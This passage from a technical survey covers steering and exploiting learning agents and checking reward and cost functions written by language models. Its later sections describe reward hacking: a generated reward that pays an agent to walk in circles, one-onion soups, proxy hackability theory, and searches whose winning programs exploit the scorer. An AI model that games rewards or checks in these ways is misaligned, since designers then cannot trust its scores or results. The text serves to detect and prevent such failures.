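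The paper illustrates the rule with a seller whose cost is 2 or 8 and a buyer whose value is 12 or 20. The designer wants them to trade at a price of 6 if the cost is 2 and the value is 12, and at 10 otherwise. Suppose the cost is really 8 and the value is 12, but the agents report a cost of 2. The seller would lose 2 at a price of 6, but only 1 under its preset alternative of selling half the quantity for 3, so it objects. A seller whose cost is 2 would earn 4 from the full sale and only 2 from the half sale, so it has no reason to object falsely.

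In a simulation of this case, both agents started with random messages and then used regret matching, choosing each message with probability proportional to its positive regret. They reached honest reporting in about 200 rounds. Two earlier mechanisms took about 2,500 and 5,000 rounds and required larger transfers during learning.

The simulation covers only one of the four combinations of cost and value. The published update formula measures regret against fixed messages, which by itself guarantees only coarse correlated equilibria, whereas the theorem covers correlated equilibria. The theorem would apply to a version of regret matching that tracks regret separately for each message sent. A designer needs such a rule because the cost and value vary, but in practice they may change before the agents have learned, and agents that adapted to one combination may respond wrongly to the next.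 The agents may also pay large fines while they experiment.

### Paying learners to change equilibrium

A designer who has to work with an existing game can pay the agents to move to a better equilibrium. *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* (Zhang, Farina and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the need for this with a stag hunt, in which two hunters do best if both go for the stag but can each catch a hare alone. Learners reach the worst equilibrium from three of the four starting points shown.

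Suppose the original payoffs lie between 0 and 1. Zhang and colleagues pay an agent a small amount α whenever it plays its part in the target equilibrium, plus a further 1 if another agent deviates in that round. The target action then earns at least α more than any other, whatever the other agents do. Each deviation adds at least α to an agent's regret, so an agent whose regret per round is r can deviate in at most a fraction r/α of rounds. The larger payment also becomes rare, because it is made only when an agent deviates.

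In the help-or-shirk game with the 1.5 bonus, the designer could add α for helping and 2 more for helping alone. Each agent would then receive at most α + 2r/α per round on top of the bonus. If the regret r is 0.005, choosing α = 0.1 limits shirking to 5% of rounds and these extra payments to 0.2 per round. If r is 0.00005, choosing α = 0.01 limits shirking to 0.5% of rounds and the extra payments to 0.02.

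The guarantee can be slow to take effect. By Hartline's bound, exponential weights could need about 3.5 million rounds to bring regret down to 0.005, though actual learners are often much faster. Regret shrinks in proportion to T^(−1/2), where T is the number of rounds. The average payment and the distance from the target therefore shrink in proportion to T^(−1/4), so halving them takes 16 times as many rounds.

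The average payment can fall to zero, but no fixed total budget is enough. Zhang and colleagues prove this with learners that stay in a bad equilibrium whenever they can do so without exceeding the permitted regret. Each time the designer offers enough to break that equilibrium, the learners collect some of the money and then return to it, until the budget eventually runs out.

In games with several steps, the designer may see only what agents did, not what they would have done in situations that didn't arise. It must then offer payments in some situations that rarely come up, and those payments must be large. Zhang and colleagues show that no fixed limit on the payment per round works for all such games. Steering is possible if the limit can grow with the number of rounds, T, but the average payment and the distance from the target shrink only in proportion to T^(−1/8), so halving them takes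 256 times as many rounds. Steering to an equilibrium in which agents randomise can also require the designer to recommend actions to them.

These payments depend on knowing what the agents want. *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (2025) notes that most earlier work on steering assumes this knowledge. It instead uses payments and signals to infer the agents' payoffs from their behaviour. *Steering No-Regret Agents in MFGs under Model Uncertainty* (2025) deals with large populations whose rewards and environment the designer has to learn. In *Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games* (Yorulmaz and Başar, 2026), the designer learns the payoffs, computes the best equilibrium and steers the agents to it, while seeing only one outcome per round. Over T rounds, the distance from the target shrinks like T^(−1/4) and the average payment like T^(−1/8).

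Yorulmaz and Başar assume that agents learn separately in each context the designer announces and have no regret within it. This assumption may not hold for an agent that carries lessons from one context to another. It also may not hold for an agent that understands the procedure, since the agent could pretend to dislike the target to get higher payments later.

### Designers that profit from a learner's weaknesses

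Many common learners, including exponential weights, are *mean-based*, meaning they almost always choose an action whose total payoff so far is close to the best. *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (Braverman, Mao and colleagues, 2017) shows how a seller can exploit this. In its example, a buyer values each round's item at 1/4 with probability 1/2, at 1/2 with probability 1/4, and at 1 with probability 1/4. The best fixed price earns the seller 1/4 per round.

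The seller instead gives the item away free to a high bid in the first half of the rounds and charges 1 for it in the second half. The buyer learns separately for each value. When its value is 1/2, a high bid gains 1/2 per round in the first half and loses 1/2 per round in the second. The total stays positive until the end, so the buyer keeps paying 1 for an item it values at 1/2. When its value is 1/4, it stops bidding after two-thirds of the rounds. The seller earns 1/3 per round on average, and the buyer has no regret because no fixed bid would have done better.

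A more elaborate schedule earns almost 1/2 per round, the item's full value to the buyer. *Selling to Multiple No-Regret Buyers* (Cai, Weinberg and colleagues, 2023) extends this result to auctions with several buyers. Braverman and colleagues also describe a better learner, which compares its results with what it would have earned by bidding as it did when its value was lower. Against that learner, the seller can earn no more than it would from the best fixed price.

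Employers can use the same trick. *Contracting with a Learning Agent* (Guruganesh, Kolumbus and colleagues, 2024) considers an agent with three levels of effort, which cost the agent 0, 1/6 and 1/2. A project worth 1 to the employer succeeds with probability 0, 1/2 and 1 at those levels. The best fixed contract earns the employer 1/3 per round. If the employer instead pays slightly more than 2/3 for each success in the first half of the rounds and nothing in the second, the agent works at full effort in the first half. It then drops to medium effort and keeps working unpaid, because medium effort's total payoff over all rounds so far stays positive until the last round. The employer earns an average of about 5/12 per round.

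The employer has to know when the relationship will end. If it went on twice as long, the agent would stop working and the employer's average would fall to 5/24, less than under the fixed contract. Guruganesh and colleagues prove that the advantage of changing the contract shrinks as the end becomes less certain. The advantage disappears against a learner with no swap regret. In some settings, exploiting a mean-based learner leaves both sides earning more than under the best fixed contract.

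Deng and colleagues give a benchmark for detecting this kind of profit. The *Stackelberg value* is the most a designer can earn by committing to one strategy, possibly a random one, when the agent responds as well as it can. Under mild conditions, a designer can earn almost this much against any no-regret learner, but can't earn more in the long run against one with no swap regret. In some games with three or more actions, it can earn more than the Stackelberg value against a mean-based learner. *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) adds that every learner without low swap regret is exploitable in some game.

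A score above the Stackelberg value in a long simulation therefore suggests that the designer is profiting from the learner. In the contract example, the designer would score 5/12 against a benchmark of 1/3, but the extra 1/12 would disappear if the real agents learned differently. An AI system that optimises a changing rule against simulated mean-based learners is rewarded for finding a schedule that exploits them, even if nobody asked it to.

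A low score can mislead too. *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (2023) describes games in which a designer can quickly discover its best commitment by playing against a learner with no swap regret, but needs exponentially many rounds against a mean-based learner.

### Simulated taxpayers and language-model bidders

The AI Economist, which Stephan Zheng and colleagues at Salesforce introduced in 2020, is an early example of designing a rule while the agents adapt to it. Simulated workers with different skills gathered wood and stone, traded them and built houses. A second learning system set the income tax rates and was rewarded for a combination of equality and productivity. Its taxes scored 16% higher on this combination than the best standard schedule tested.

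The workers learned to lower their taxes by alternating between high and low incomes. Suppose the tax rate is 50% on the first 100 of income and 20% on the rest. A worker who earns 100 in each of two years pays 100 in total, while a worker who earns nothing in the first year and 200 in the second pays only 70. Alternating saves tax only where rates fall as income rises, and the learned schedules mixed rising and falling rates. The tax designer still did well because it trained against workers who used this strategy.

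The learned tax's score could not reflect tricks the workers had not found. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) warns that reinforcement learning is sensitive to its settings and starting point and can settle on a poor policy without any sign that something is wrong. A tax may therefore look hard to avoid only because the workers learned badly. Zheng and colleagues also tested a learned tax on people in a simplified version of the game, where it produced a similar balance of equality and productivity to a standard economic formula. The 16% advantage did not clearly carry over, though the change of game may explain part of the difference.

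Language models may not bid their true value even when a rule is strategyproof. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* tested two models in a second-price auction in which the highest bidder valued the item at 90. Llama 4 Scout bid exactly 90 in all 30 trials. Llama 3.1 8B did so in only one, and its bids ranged from 75 to 100, though they averaged close to 90.

The right bidder still won every time, because with rivals at 40 and 65, any bid from 75 to 100 wins at the same price. But a bid of 75 would lose to a rival at 80 and forgo a profit of 10, and a bid of 100 would beat a rival at 95 at a loss of 5. A designer has to place rival bids close to the bidder's true value to expose such errors.

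At first, Llama 4 Scout seemed less truthful because the program that read its replies mistakenly took the first number in each one instead of the last. Both models in the trials are small open models from one developer, so the trials are not evidence about how the strongest current models bid.

### A test protocol

A designer should therefore vary the agents as well as the rule. The table lists four things to vary and what a failure would look like.

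| What to vary | What to run | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Learning algorithm | Exponential weights, a learner with no swap regret, reinforcement learning, language models | The score depends on the learner, or exceeds the Stackelberg value |
| Starting point | Random starts, and starts at every known bad equilibrium | Runs end in different places, although every agent has low regret |
| Population | Small and large groups, identical copies and mixtures | Cooperation breaks down as the group grows, or copies all switch at once |
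| Exploiters | An agent trained only to profit while the others behave as intended | The exploiter earns more than an honest agent would in its place |

The designer should test the rule on at least one learning algorithm that was not used in the search for it. Each run should continue well after play seems to have settled, and the designer should record the worst stretch as well as the average. Otherwise, the designer could mistake a cycle like the auditor's for an equilibrium.

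Random starts can miss a rare failure. If 1% of starting points lead to a bad outcome, 300 independent runs have about a 5% chance of missing them all. Starting agents at a known bad equilibrium is more informative because it shows whether they can leave. In the help-or-shirk game with only the 1.5 bonus, agents that start by shirking keep shirking, but they should leave that equilibrium if a lone helper is promised 2.5.

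Group size can change the result even if the incentives look the same. Suppose ten agents play a version of help-or-shirk in which helping benefits an agent only if all the others help. Each agent needs an 80% chance that the other nine all help, so each of them would have to help about 97.6% of the time. The designer's guarantees can also fail. *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) gives a game with two learners in which the designer earns less than its Stackelberg value. This can't happen with one learner under the conditions of Deng and colleagues.

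Exploiters need more freedom than ordinary learners. In *Learning Recommender Mechanisms for Bayesian Stochastic Games*, Guresti, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2025) design a system that asks agents for their types and recommends a policy to each. While training the system, they also train agents to deviate from it. A deviating agent may both lie about its type and ignore its recommendation, because the lie can lead the system to give the other agents policies that are easy to exploit. They separately test what an agent would gain by refusing to take part. A designer could add exploiters that control two accounts, share their profits with a partner, or accept losses now to influence how the rule changes later.

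An exploiter may find no loophole in a rule because the exploiter is weak. The designer can test it first on a rule with a known loophole, such as the first-price auction in which a bidder with value 0.8 can gain 0.16 over truthful bidding. If the exploiter gains much less than 0.16 there, its failure to profit from a new rule is weak evidence that the new rule has no loophole.

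## Checking reward and cost functions written by a language model

A language model can write a reward function in seconds, but the designer has to train agents with it to find out how they behave, and training a simulated robot can take hours. The designer can find some faults before training by running the function on recorded situations or calculating the reward it would give each agent, but other faults appear only in what the agents learn to do.

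### How language models write rewards

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, introduced a loop that many later systems have adapted. GPT-4 receives the source code of a simulated environment and a short description of the task. The search then repeats four steps:

1. GPT-4 writes 16 reward functions in Python, each a combination of named components, such as the distance between a robot's fingers and an object.
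2. A standard learning algorithm trains a policy on each function.
3. A separate task score, such as the success rate, picks the best of the 16.
4. GPT-4 receives the best function, along with a list of how its components and the task score changed during training, and writes 16 new versions.

For each task, Ma and colleagues ran a five-round search five times, which takes up to 400 training runs. On 29 simulated robot tasks, the resulting rewards beat expert-written ones 83% of the time, with an average normalised improvement of 52%.

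*Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao et al., 2023) added human feedback. The system first runs the generated code and returns any error messages to the model, which cut the error rate from 10% to nearly zero. After training, a user watches videos of the agent and describes what is wrong. When a four-legged robot told to lie down lay the wrong way up, one sentence of feedback corrected it. On 13 of 17 manipulation tasks, the generated rewards worked about as well as expert-written ones or better.

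Later systems mostly change how the search uses earlier results. *Beyond Scripted Search* (Li, Tan and Wang, 2026) examined a search that explores a tree of revisions and found that 79% of the functions the search had tested never influenced a later prompt. The paper's system, ARBO, stores every function with its training curves and error messages, and an AI agent decides which of these files to read before it writes the next batch. With the same number of training runs, ARBO's average success rate on ten two-handed manipulation tasks was 29.9% higher than the average for earlier methods. A separate program trains the policies and records the scores, and the agent cannot run that program or edit its records.

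All these systems try to solve the same problem:

maximise F(A(R)) over reward functions R,

where A(R) is the policy that the learning algorithm produces from R, and F is the task score. This is the two-level problem again, with F as the designer's objective. The search never judges R directly, so it has no reason to correct a fault that F doesn't measure. Xie and colleagues give the example of a robot that opens a cabinet by pulling the edge of the door instead of the handle. This could damage the door, but the success rate would be the same.

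In *The End of Reward Engineering*, Su, Sun and Yu (2026) argue that designers of multi-agent systems will increasingly state goals in ordinary language and let a language model write the reward functions. They expect such goals to be easier for people to review. But the agents still train on the reward function, so someone who approves only the stated goal hasn't checked what the agents will learn from. Su and colleagues accept that a model can write a plausible but unsafe reward, and they suggest restricting rewards to safe templates, having a second model or a formal verifier check them, and requiring human approval where safety is critical.

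### What training statistics can hide

*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) studied rewards for small grid worlds. In one, DoorKey, an agent must find a key, open a door and reach a goal, and the environment gives a reward only at the end. One generated reward function added 0.02 for every step forward. Reaching the goal earns at most 1, so 50 steps in any direction earn as much as finishing. The agent learned to walk in circles, collecting a high reward while reaching the goal only about 5% of the time.

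A designer who looked only at the average reward would think training had gone well. The success rate shows that there is a problem but doesn't identify the cause. Wang and colleagues therefore tested how much it helps to tell the model about likely causes. In the full version of their method, the model receives the results of a short training run, a list of common faults and automatic warnings. For example, if the average reward is above 0.5 but the success rate is below 20%, the model receives a warning that the agent may be collecting bonuses without finishing the task. The table gives average success rates over ten runs. KeyCorridor is another grid world with a locked door.

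| What the model receives | DoorKey | KeyCorridor |
|---|---|---|
| No extra reward, so no model | 2.3% | 11.7% |
| One attempt, no feedback | 58.3% | 31.2% |
| Scores only | 68.6% | 11.5% |
| Scores and a list of common faults | 87.6% | 70.7% |
| Scores, the list and automatic warnings | 97.6% | 86.7% |

The list accounts for much of the improvement, and the differences between the last two rows could be due to chance. In a stricter test, Wang and colleagues gave the one-attempt version the same list and a complete description of the environment. They compared it with the full method using three language models on both tasks, and none of the six differences was statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. There is therefore good evidence that warning the model about known faults helps, but much less evidence that diagnosing each function automatically does.

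The automatic warnings can also do harm. In a smaller test with three runs per version, switching off the warning about unearned bonuses raised success on KeyCorridor from 71% to 100%. Wang and colleagues suspect that false alarms caused unnecessary rewrites. An agent that is still learning may collect many bonuses before it first completes the task, so a high reward with a low success rate doesn't prove that the reward function is faulty.

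Some added rewards are worse than none. In LavaGap, where the agent has to avoid lava, it succeeded 64.4% of the time without an added reward, 38.2% with the language model's first reward and 54.4% with the revised one. A designer who compared only the two generated rewards would see an improvement and miss that the agent did better with neither.

Results also depend heavily on which function the model writes. In DoorKey, Wang and colleagues attributed about 96% of the variation in success (uncertainty interval 66% to 100%) to differences between generated functions, and little to chance in training. A designer should therefore approve a particular function and keep it fixed, because the same prompt may produce a much worse one next time.

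Basic software tests remain useful. Some functions in the study used the wrong numbers for actions or read information the environment didn't provide, and these errors disappeared when the prompt described the environment completely. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) checks that each function runs and returns output of the right shape and type, though the function that rewarded walking in circles could pass all these tests.

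### When a proxy reward can be exploited

A reward written by a model is a proxy for what the designer wants. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy *hackable* if it ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order to the true reward. An agent could then raise its proxy reward and lower the true reward by switching from one policy to the other. If no such pair exists, the proxy is *unhackable*, and increasing the proxy reward can never reduce the true reward.

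In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. A proxy that gives 1 for the attic and 0 for the other rooms ranks cleaning only the attic above cleaning the other two, although the owner prefers the other two. A proxy that gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom is unhackable as long as the robot just chooses which set of rooms to clean, because the kitchen is never worth enough to outweigh a difference in the total value of the other two rooms.

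But that changes if the robot can randomise. Suppose one policy always cleans only the attic, and another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic half the time. The proxy scores the first policy higher (1 against 0.5), but the owner values the second more (1.5 against 1).

Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in general. If agents can use any randomised policy, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same value. The reason is geometric. A policy's value is

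J(π) = Σ R(s, a) × (expected discounted number of times that π takes action a in state s).

These visit counts represent each policy as a point in space. A reward function is a direction in that space, and a policy's value depends on how far its point lies in that direction. Let r₁ and r₂ be the directions of the true reward and the proxy, after removing any part that affects all policies equally and scaling both to length 1, and let θ be the angle between them. A small step in the direction r₂ − r₁ changes the proxy value in proportion to 1 − cos θ and the true value in proportion to cos θ − 1, so the proxy value rises and the true value falls unless θ is 0. If a policy takes every action with nonzero probability, a small enough step in any available direction leads to another policy, so this harmful step is always possible from such a policy.

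The result still holds if the designer considers only policies that come close to the best proxy score, or only those that are almost deterministic. But for a finite list of policies, a useful unhackable proxy exists. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects that theorem slightly by adding the condition that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line. It also proves that an inaccurate simulator can rank policies wrongly even if the reward is perfect, and that this is essentially unavoidable when the set of policies is large.

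A designer therefore can't expect to show that an imperfect proxy is completely safe to optimise. But a hackable proxy won't necessarily cause trouble, because training may never reach the policies that it ranks wrongly. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition may be too strict, because it counts even policies with a low proxy reward and a high true reward, which training on the proxy is unlikely to find.

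*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a weaker standard that compares the optimised policy with a base policy, such as typical human driving. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under the base policy, and hacking occurs if optimising the proxy yields less true reward than the base policy earns. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that its repaired rewards meet this standard, so the best policy under a repaired reward earns at least as much true reward as the base policy. A designer who can measure the true outcome can run the same comparison after training.

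### Measuring which actions a reward favours

Urgun and Gungor measure a reward function's incentives before training and use the results to repair it. Their main test is again the Overcooked layout in which one chef supplies the other across a counter and earns no bonus for it. The bonus of 5 for picking up a soup also has a loophole, because chefs can start cooking with fewer than the three onions a valid soup needs. In 150 test episodes after training on these bonuses, the chefs delivered 407 soups, all of them worthless, including 386 that contained a single onion.

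Urgun and Gungor restrict what the language model can write. A reward program has to be a sum of 1 to 12 named terms, written in a limited version of the numerical language NumPy. It can use facts such as positions, held objects and whether a recipe is valid, before and after each step. Automatic checks reject a program if it has the wrong form, gives different answers for the same input, returns infinite or undefined values, or exceeds a size limit. With n agents, agent i then trains on

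(task reward)/n + (sum of the program's terms for agent i, limited to between −8 and 8).

The restrictions rule out crashes and enormous bonuses. They don't rule out paying 5 for a worthless soup, so a second check measures which actions the reward favours. It takes a recorded situation and runs the simulator for one step twice. In one run, an agent uses the object in front of it while its partner stays still, and in the other run, both stay still. The difference in the agent's reward is

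dᵢ = rᵢ(agent i acts) − rᵢ(both stay still).

Urgun and Gungor decide in advance that this difference should be positive for starting or picking up a valid soup and negative for starting or picking up an invalid one. Under the built-in bonuses, it is +5 for picking up an invalid soup and 0 for starting one.

The language model, GPT-6.1 Sol, used these measurements to revise the program in two rounds. The table shows one training run per version.

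| Reward program | Difference for starting an invalid soup | Difference for picking one up | Task return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in bonuses | 0.00 | +5.00 | 2.0 |
| Penalties for both invalid events | −1.00 | −0.50 | 0.0 |
| Shared credit for placing ingredients added | −0.50 | +0.01 | 110.7 |
| Pickup difference corrected | −0.50 | −0.01 | 111.3 |
| Pickup difference corrected and supplier credited for valid soups | −0.50 | −0.01 | 128.7 |

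Penalising both invalid events gave the reward the right sign in each case, but the chefs then delivered nothing. The penalties discouraged bad soups but still gave the ingredient supplier no reason to help make good ones. The next version worked even though it still gave a reward of 0.01 for picking up an invalid soup. Checking single steps can therefore reveal a bad incentive but not whether agents will learn the task. It compares two actions in one situation, whereas the deviation gain compares whole policies.

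Urgun and Gungor then retrained the selected program with five new random seeds, which set the chance events in training. The average return was 87.2, well below the 128.7 that had led to its selection. They compared the program with the old bonuses shared equally, a version of the Eureka loop, and the same AI agent without the incentive measurements. The two AI agents and the Eureka version used the same language model and maximum search budget. The intervals are 95% uncertainty intervals for the repaired reward's advantage.

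| Compared with | Its return | Advantage after normal training | Advantage after doubled training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old bonuses, shared | 65.6 | −8.8 to 50.3 | −9.6 to 44.3 |
| Eureka pattern | 65.1 | 2.5 to 41.7 | −13.7 to 28.0 |
| Agent without measurements | 37.3 | 5.9 to 93.9 | −0.4 to 132.7 |

After normal training, only the interval for the shared bonuses includes zero, but after doubled training all three intervals do. The comparison also isn't quite even, because the Eureka search started from the shared bonuses while both agents started from the faulty built-in ones.

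In another kitchen layout, the agent without measurements found the recipe problem by itself, and its reward scored 372.1, compared with 380.4 for the agent that had them. The measurements may therefore help most when the model would otherwise miss the fault. Urgun and Gungor ran each search only once, and every experiment used two agents and the same language model. They also built the measurements by hand for each task, so someone had to know that a one-onion soup was worthless before the check could detect it.

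### Measuring who gets the credit

The same study includes a foraging game in which two agents must stand next to a food item together to collect it. A hand-written reward function gives each agent a bonus for approaching its nearest food, which can lead them to different items. Suppose food X is 2 steps from the first agent and 8 from the second, while food Y is 5 steps from both. They could meet at Y after 5 steps. If the first agent moves a step towards X and away from Y, it earns the bonus, but the earliest possible meeting is now 6 steps away.

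Urgun and Gungor defined the agents' joint distance to food by taking the distance from each food to the farther agent, then choosing the smallest of these distances. When an agent approached its own nearest food but increased the joint distance, the hand-written reward still gave it 0.056 on average, while the repaired reward gave it −0.010. The repair also raised the average reward for reducing the joint distance from 0.031 to 0.086. Agents collected all the food in 75.3% of episodes with the repaired reward, versus 43.3% with the hand-written one and 52.7% for the agent without measurements.

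In another Overcooked experiment, Urgun and Gungor changed only who received the credit for putting an ingredient in the pot. Under the repaired reward, the cook gets 4.5 and the supplier gets 1.5 when the cook does this. The new version gave all 6 to the cook. Replaying 120,000 recorded steps confirmed that the team's total extra reward was the same under both versions. With no share of the placement credit, the supplier mostly stopped supplying ingredients. Useful ingredient placements fell from 13.8 to 2.1 per episode, and the average return fell by 67.7, to 0.4.

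A designer who checked only the team's total reward would find no difference between these versions. The difference also disappears if the learning algorithm adds up all the rewards and trains every agent on the total. Before approving a reward program, a designer therefore needs to know whether the learning algorithm keeps each agent's reward separate, because a program that works when rewards are added together could fail when they are kept separate.

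### Cost functions

In robot control, "cost function" often means the quantity a motion planner tries to minimise. *CoRAL* (2026) uses a language model to write such a function for handling objects, with weighted terms such as distance to the goal, contact, force and effort. This function is a reward with the sign reversed, so the same checks apply.

In safe reinforcement learning, a cost measures harm or rule-breaking and stays separate from the reward. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the standard problem:

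maximise J(π), subject to J_C(π) ≤ d,

where J(π) is the expected reward, J_C(π) is the expected discounted total cost, and d is the limit. A common method trains the agent on the reward minus λ times the excess cost. It tends to raise λ while the agent exceeds the limit and lower it otherwise, so the designer doesn't have to guess the right penalty.

Setting the cost limit d to zero or raising the penalty weight λ doesn't help if the cost function omits a hazard. If the function counts collisions with walls but not with people, these changes only make the agent more careful about walls. They may also increase the danger to people if the agent passes closer to them to avoid walls.

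#### Testing a model-written cost function

Language models have written many reward functions but few cost functions for safety. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (Xue, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) studies robots that must learn from recorded data containing almost no accidents. A language model turns a written safety rule into a function that labels each situation safe or unsafe. The function must flag every recorded violation, of which there are at most 100, and 10% to 30% of the safe situations. The second requirement makes the function cautious, which is useful because a robot that has not yet hit anything may already be moving too fast to stop.

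In one task, a robot pushes a box and must stay at least 0.3 metres from hazards and avoid touching pillars. The model's first function flagged any situation with a hazard within 0.3 metres or a pillar within 0.45 metres, which included only 2% of the safe situations. After feedback, the model raised the distances to 0.6 and 0.75 metres, and the function flagged 40% of the safe situations. The final version used 0.45 and 0.6 metres.

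Another task limits a walking robot's speed to 2.3415. The first function caught only 98 of the 100 recorded violations, even though it flagged any speed within 5% of the limit. It missed some because the robot's observation gives its speed at the end of each step, and the robot may have moved faster during the step. A 10% margin caught 99, so the model widened it to 15%. Comparing the code with the written rule would not have revealed the problem, because the code applied the rule to a measurement that could miss violations.

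In experiments without the tests, the trained policies were much less safe. With the full method, one learning algorithm met the study's safety standard on 15 of 17 tasks, compared with none when it used the accident-free data alone, but its average reward fell from 0.50 to 0.14 on a normalised scale. The standard allowed an average of up to 10 units of cost per episode, so a "safe" policy could still break the rule.

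Catching 100 out of 100 violations is also weak evidence that the function would catch others. If the violations were a fresh random sample, the designer could be 95% confident that the function misses no more than about 3% of such violations. That bound doesn't apply here, because the model had revised its function to catch these particular violations. The test also doesn't cover hazards missing from the sample. If none of the 100 violations involved a pillar, a function that ignored pillars could still pass by applying stricter limits to the other hazards. The designer should therefore construct at least one unsafe situation for every hazard in the written rule, and keep some violations hidden from the model for a final test.

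#### How large a penalty has to be

If a cost function or sensor catches only some violations, the penalty has to make up for the ones it misses. Suppose breaking a rule gains the agent g, the chance of detection is p, and the agent keeps the gain even if caught. A penalty L deters it only if

pL > g, or L > g/p.

For a gain of 3 and a detection chance of 0.2, the penalty must exceed 15. If the true detection chance is 0.1, the penalty must exceed 30, so a designer who overestimates the detection chance will set the penalty too low.

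False alarms raise the required penalty further, because the agent is sometimes penalized even when it obeys the rule. If this happens with probability f, the condition becomes L > g/(p − f). A false-alarm rate of 0.01 raises the minimum in the example from 15 to about 15.8. If f is as large as p, no penalty works.

A sensible limit on reward size can also make a penalty too small to deter an agent. Urgun and Gungor's system limits each agent's extra reward to between −8 and 8 per step, so a penalty of 16 would take away at most 8. With a detection chance of 0.2, the limit would reduce the expected loss from 3.2 to 1.6, which is below the gain of 3. The designer therefore has to check the penalty after the limit is applied.

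#### What a cost limit permits

A limit on expected cost applies only to the average across episodes. If each collision costs 1, a limit of 0.05 per episode lets an agent collide once in every 20 episodes, or ten times in one episode out of 200. If even one collision is unacceptable, the designer needs a different requirement.

*Curriculum Design for Trajectory-Constrained Agent* (2025) uses a stricter rule that rewards the agent only if the whole episode stays within the cost limit. This still doesn't guarantee that every episode complies. Suppose a careful route always earns 1, and a shortcut earns 1.1 except for the 5% of the time when it breaks the limit and earns nothing. The shortcut averages 0.95 × 1.1 = 1.045, so the agent takes it. Xue and colleagues instead aim for zero total cost, although their trained policies don't always achieve it.

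Discounting can hide late violations. The usual formula multiplies a cost at step t by γᵗ. With γ = 0.99, a collision at step 300 counts as only 0.049, so an agent that is certain to collide once then would satisfy a limit of 0.05. To limit the number of collisions, the designer has to add them up without discounting.

Individual limits also add up across agents. If ten agents may each cause 0.05 collisions per episode, the group may cause 0.5. If each agent causes at most one, and they do so independently, about 40% of episodes will contain a collision. To keep the group's limit at 0.05, the designer could limit each agent to 0.005 or set a separate limit on the total, since methods such as *PPO-EAL* (2026) allow several cost functions with their own limits. The designer then has to decide which agents' cost functions should count each collision. If a collision counts against only one of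 the two agents involved, the other has no reason to avoid it.

### A checklist for reward and cost programs

The cheapest checks come first, so that a program with an obvious fault never reaches training.

Before training:

1. Write down the intended outcome, how to measure it and every known hazard. Keep this measure separate from the reward, and don't let the model that writes the reward change it.
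2. Give the model a complete description of the environment and a list of common faults.
3. Check the program's form, its output, whether it is deterministic and whether its values stay within the allowed size. Confirm that the size limit doesn't weaken any penalty the design depends on.
4. Calculate the most an agent could earn by repeating each bonus for a whole episode. If this exceeds the reward for finishing, rewrite the bonus or use potential-based shaping.
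5. Replay recorded situations and compare the reward for useful, useless and harmful actions. Include cases that the model did not see while revising the program.
6. List what each agent receives for every joint achievement, and confirm whether the learner keeps these rewards separate.
7. Test the cost function on at least one constructed example of each hazard, on violations that the model has not seen and on safe situations.
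8. Work out the smallest penalty that deters each violation, using a cautious estimate of the detection chance. Add up the cost limits across agents and without discounting.

With training:

9. Run short training trials and look for a high reward with a low task score. Treat this as a reason to investigate, because it may only mean that the agents are still learning.
10. Fix the program and train it fully with new random seeds. Compare the results with training on the task reward alone and with a policy already known to be acceptable.
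11. Count what the agents actually did, including worthless deliveries and violations, and watch some complete episodes.
12. Move credit from one agent to another while keeping the team total fixed, and retrain. A large change in the result means that the program depends on this allocation.
13. Hold the other agents' policies fixed and train one agent to earn as much as it can under the program. Check whether it gains by abandoning the intended behaviour.
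14. Repeat the relevant checks if the learning algorithm, the number of agents or the simulator changes.

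## When the search exploits the check or the designing system has its own aims

A test that is reliable for a single rule can let a bad rule through when a search runs it on hundreds of candidates. Suppose the test wrongly passes 1% of bad rules, and the search tries 500 bad rules whose results are independent. The chance that the test rejects all of them is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%, so at least one passes about 99% of the time. If the search returns whatever passes, the designer will almost certainly end up with a bad rule.

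The rarer good rules are, the less a pass is worth. Let q be the share of candidates that are good, and suppose the test passes all of these and a share f of the bad ones. Among the rules that pass, the share of good ones is

q / (q + (1 − q)f).

With f = 0.01, 99% of accepted candidates are good if half of all candidates are, but only 9% if one in a thousand is. Trying more candidates doesn't change these percentages. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) studied language models that write programs until one passes a set of tests. Programs that passed were wrong more often when the model was weaker. A proof checker avoids the problem because it never accepts a false proof, so f is zero.

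Many searches keep the highest-scoring candidate instead of the first one to pass. Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, calculate the effect when scores and true quality are jointly normal with correlation ρ, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The winner's true quality then averages ρ times its score. With 500 candidates, the best score averages about 3.04, so if ρ is 0.5, the winner's true quality averages only about 1.52.

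In that model, more candidates still help. But they can do harm when the highest scores come from candidates that fool the scorer. In a small experiment, Reddy and Karmakar picked short programs with a scorer that had learned to judge them by surface features. The chosen program's accuracy on test points peaked at around 512 candidates and fell to 0.10 at 2,048, barely above the 0.08 of a random pick. Choosing by running the programs raised accuracy to 0.83. In a larger version of the experiment, quality levelled off instead of falling.

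Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, found such exploits in searches where a language model repeatedly edits the best programs found so far. In a task to schedule 300 transactions, the winning program scheduled only three and scored about five times as high as the best program the model wrote from scratch. When Oved and colleagues counted only programs that scheduled every transaction, the advantage shrank to 2%. In the worst run, the 69 highest-scoring programs all used the same exploit.

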